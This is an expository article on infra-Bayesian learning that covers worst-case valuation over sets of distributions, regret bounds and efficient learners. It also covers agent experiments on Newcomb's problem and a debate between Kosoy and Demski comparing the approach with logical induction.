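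Infra-Bayesian learning allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. For each action, the hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single one. The agent values each action by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set, and takes the action with the highest value. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red. If the agent considers every probability of red from 40 to 60 per cent possible, the bet is worth $40 to it. A bet on black is also worth $40, whereas under any single probability the two values would add up to $100.

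Learning takes the form of a repeated game. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis from a known list. On each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action, the adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it, and the learner sees the outcome. Let V* be the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret is

R_T = T · V* − (expected total reward).

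This notion of regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. It does not depend on what an untaken action would have paid on a particular day.

Kosoy proved that a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to roughly √T for a large class of hypotheses defined by linear equations, but gave no guarantee about computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. At this rate, the average regret per round shrinks about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Several small generalisations of the special case are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them is unlikely to exist.

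A simpler learner in the same paper shows how the method combines optimism and pessimism. For each action, it keeps a deliberately small set of candidate average outcomes. Because the set is small, its worst case may be too optimistic. The learner repeats the action with the best worst case for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the action's set, it enlarges that set. It needs few enlargements, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3).

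*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach with a bound on regret, based on how much reward a learner could be missing under hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from a reference model. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) extends it to prediction without actions. The learner may give several answers at once, and succeeds if one of them is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

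### What an infra-Bayesian agent learns in Newcomb's problem

Suppose a learner in the repeated Newcomb's problem has on its list the hypothesis that one-boxing always yields $10 and two-boxing always yields $1. With a perfect predictor, this hypothesis is true and V* is $10. If the learner's regret grows more slowly than T, its average reward approaches $10, so it one-boxes on nearly every day. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy notes that a standard algorithm can learn a finite list of hypotheses when nothing carries over from one episode to the next.

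A vaguer hypothesis fits the same observations equally well, namely that the large box may contain any amount up to $10, whatever the agent does. Under this hypothesis, the worst-case value is $0 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, so V* is only $1. An agent that two-boxed forever would therefore satisfy the regret bound unless the list also contained a sharper hypothesis.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and ran it on Newcomb's problem with the same $1 and $10. Their predictor has accuracy α, so one-boxing pays 10α dollars on average and two-boxing pays 11 − 10α. These are equal at α = 0.55, and the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment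 shows that it can calculate the best policy when the predictor responds to its policy, but not that it can discover this from experience.

Another of their experiments measures how pessimism affects regret. One of two options gives a reward more often, but in risky worlds it can also lead to a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability. A Bayesian agent that assigned a 1 per cent probability to the world being risky had a median regret of about 610. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

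The agent's update rule also accounts for what would have happened in cases that an observation has ruled out. Suppose a coin is fair under each of two models. Tails pays $8 under the first model and nothing under the second. After heads, action X pays nothing under the first model and $6 under the second, while action Y pays $4 under both. Before the toss, planning X has an expected value of $4 under the first model and $3 under the second, while planning Y has expected values of $6 and $2, so X has the better worst case. After heads, an agent that ignored the tails payoff would switch to Y, because Y's worst case is $4 and X's is $0. The infra-Bayesian rule still counts the $4 that tails contributed to the expected value under the first model, so the agent keeps to X.

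Garrabrant's random-bit problem requires this consistency between plan and action, because the reward after one bit depends on what the agent would have done after the other. But the experiments covered only problems without lasting state, and multi-step decisions remain future work.

### Whether a loss to traders matters

Kosoy objected to Dutch books on the grounds that losses to imaginary traders need not matter to an agent. Regret bounds are consistent with this objection because they measure the reward that the agent fails to get. In his reply to her, Demski also said he would welcome a formal link between exploitability and more practical criteria, and thought he might be able to defend his position without Dutch books.

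Bounded inductive rationality supplies part of such a link. Its hypotheses earn and lose the agent's actual reward, so a violation of coverage means the agent has ignored a promise without evidence against it. However, the theory's conditions do not make beliefs about related sentences fit together. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could add this coherence, which logical inductors have. They also conjecture that logical inductors with some randomised choices could be used to build their agents.

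Demski thinks markets have an advantage in combining partial knowledge. In his account, infra-Bayesian learning ends with the single most useful partial model, whereas a logical inductor learns all the partial models that apply.

The two also disagree about goals that no finite record can show to have failed, such as pressing a button someday. Demski considers a logical inductor's ability to price such goals an advantage. Kosoy doubts that a theory of rationality has to include them, but said that a theory would convince her if it kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals. Demski agreed that logical induction is not that theory. He suspects that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. It might be a market with separate buying and selling prices, where the gap between them expresses the uncertainty that infra-Bayesians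 represent by a set of distributions.

Kosoy proposes to handle logical uncertainty by treating the results of computations as another unknown part of the environment. Demski asked whether this could represent any agent of the kind he has in mind, and warned that simulating such an agent might take far more computation than being one. Kosoy was fairly sure that it could represent them. She conceded that treating every hypothesis as a black-box program would take a lot of computation, but suggested using such programs as components of hypotheses that also have some explicit structure. In the same exchange, she hoped for feasible algorithms with regret bounds over a rich class of hypotheses. The polynomial-time learner of 2026 has such a bound for a narrow class with linear rewards and constraints, and the hardness results show that this class can't be widened much.
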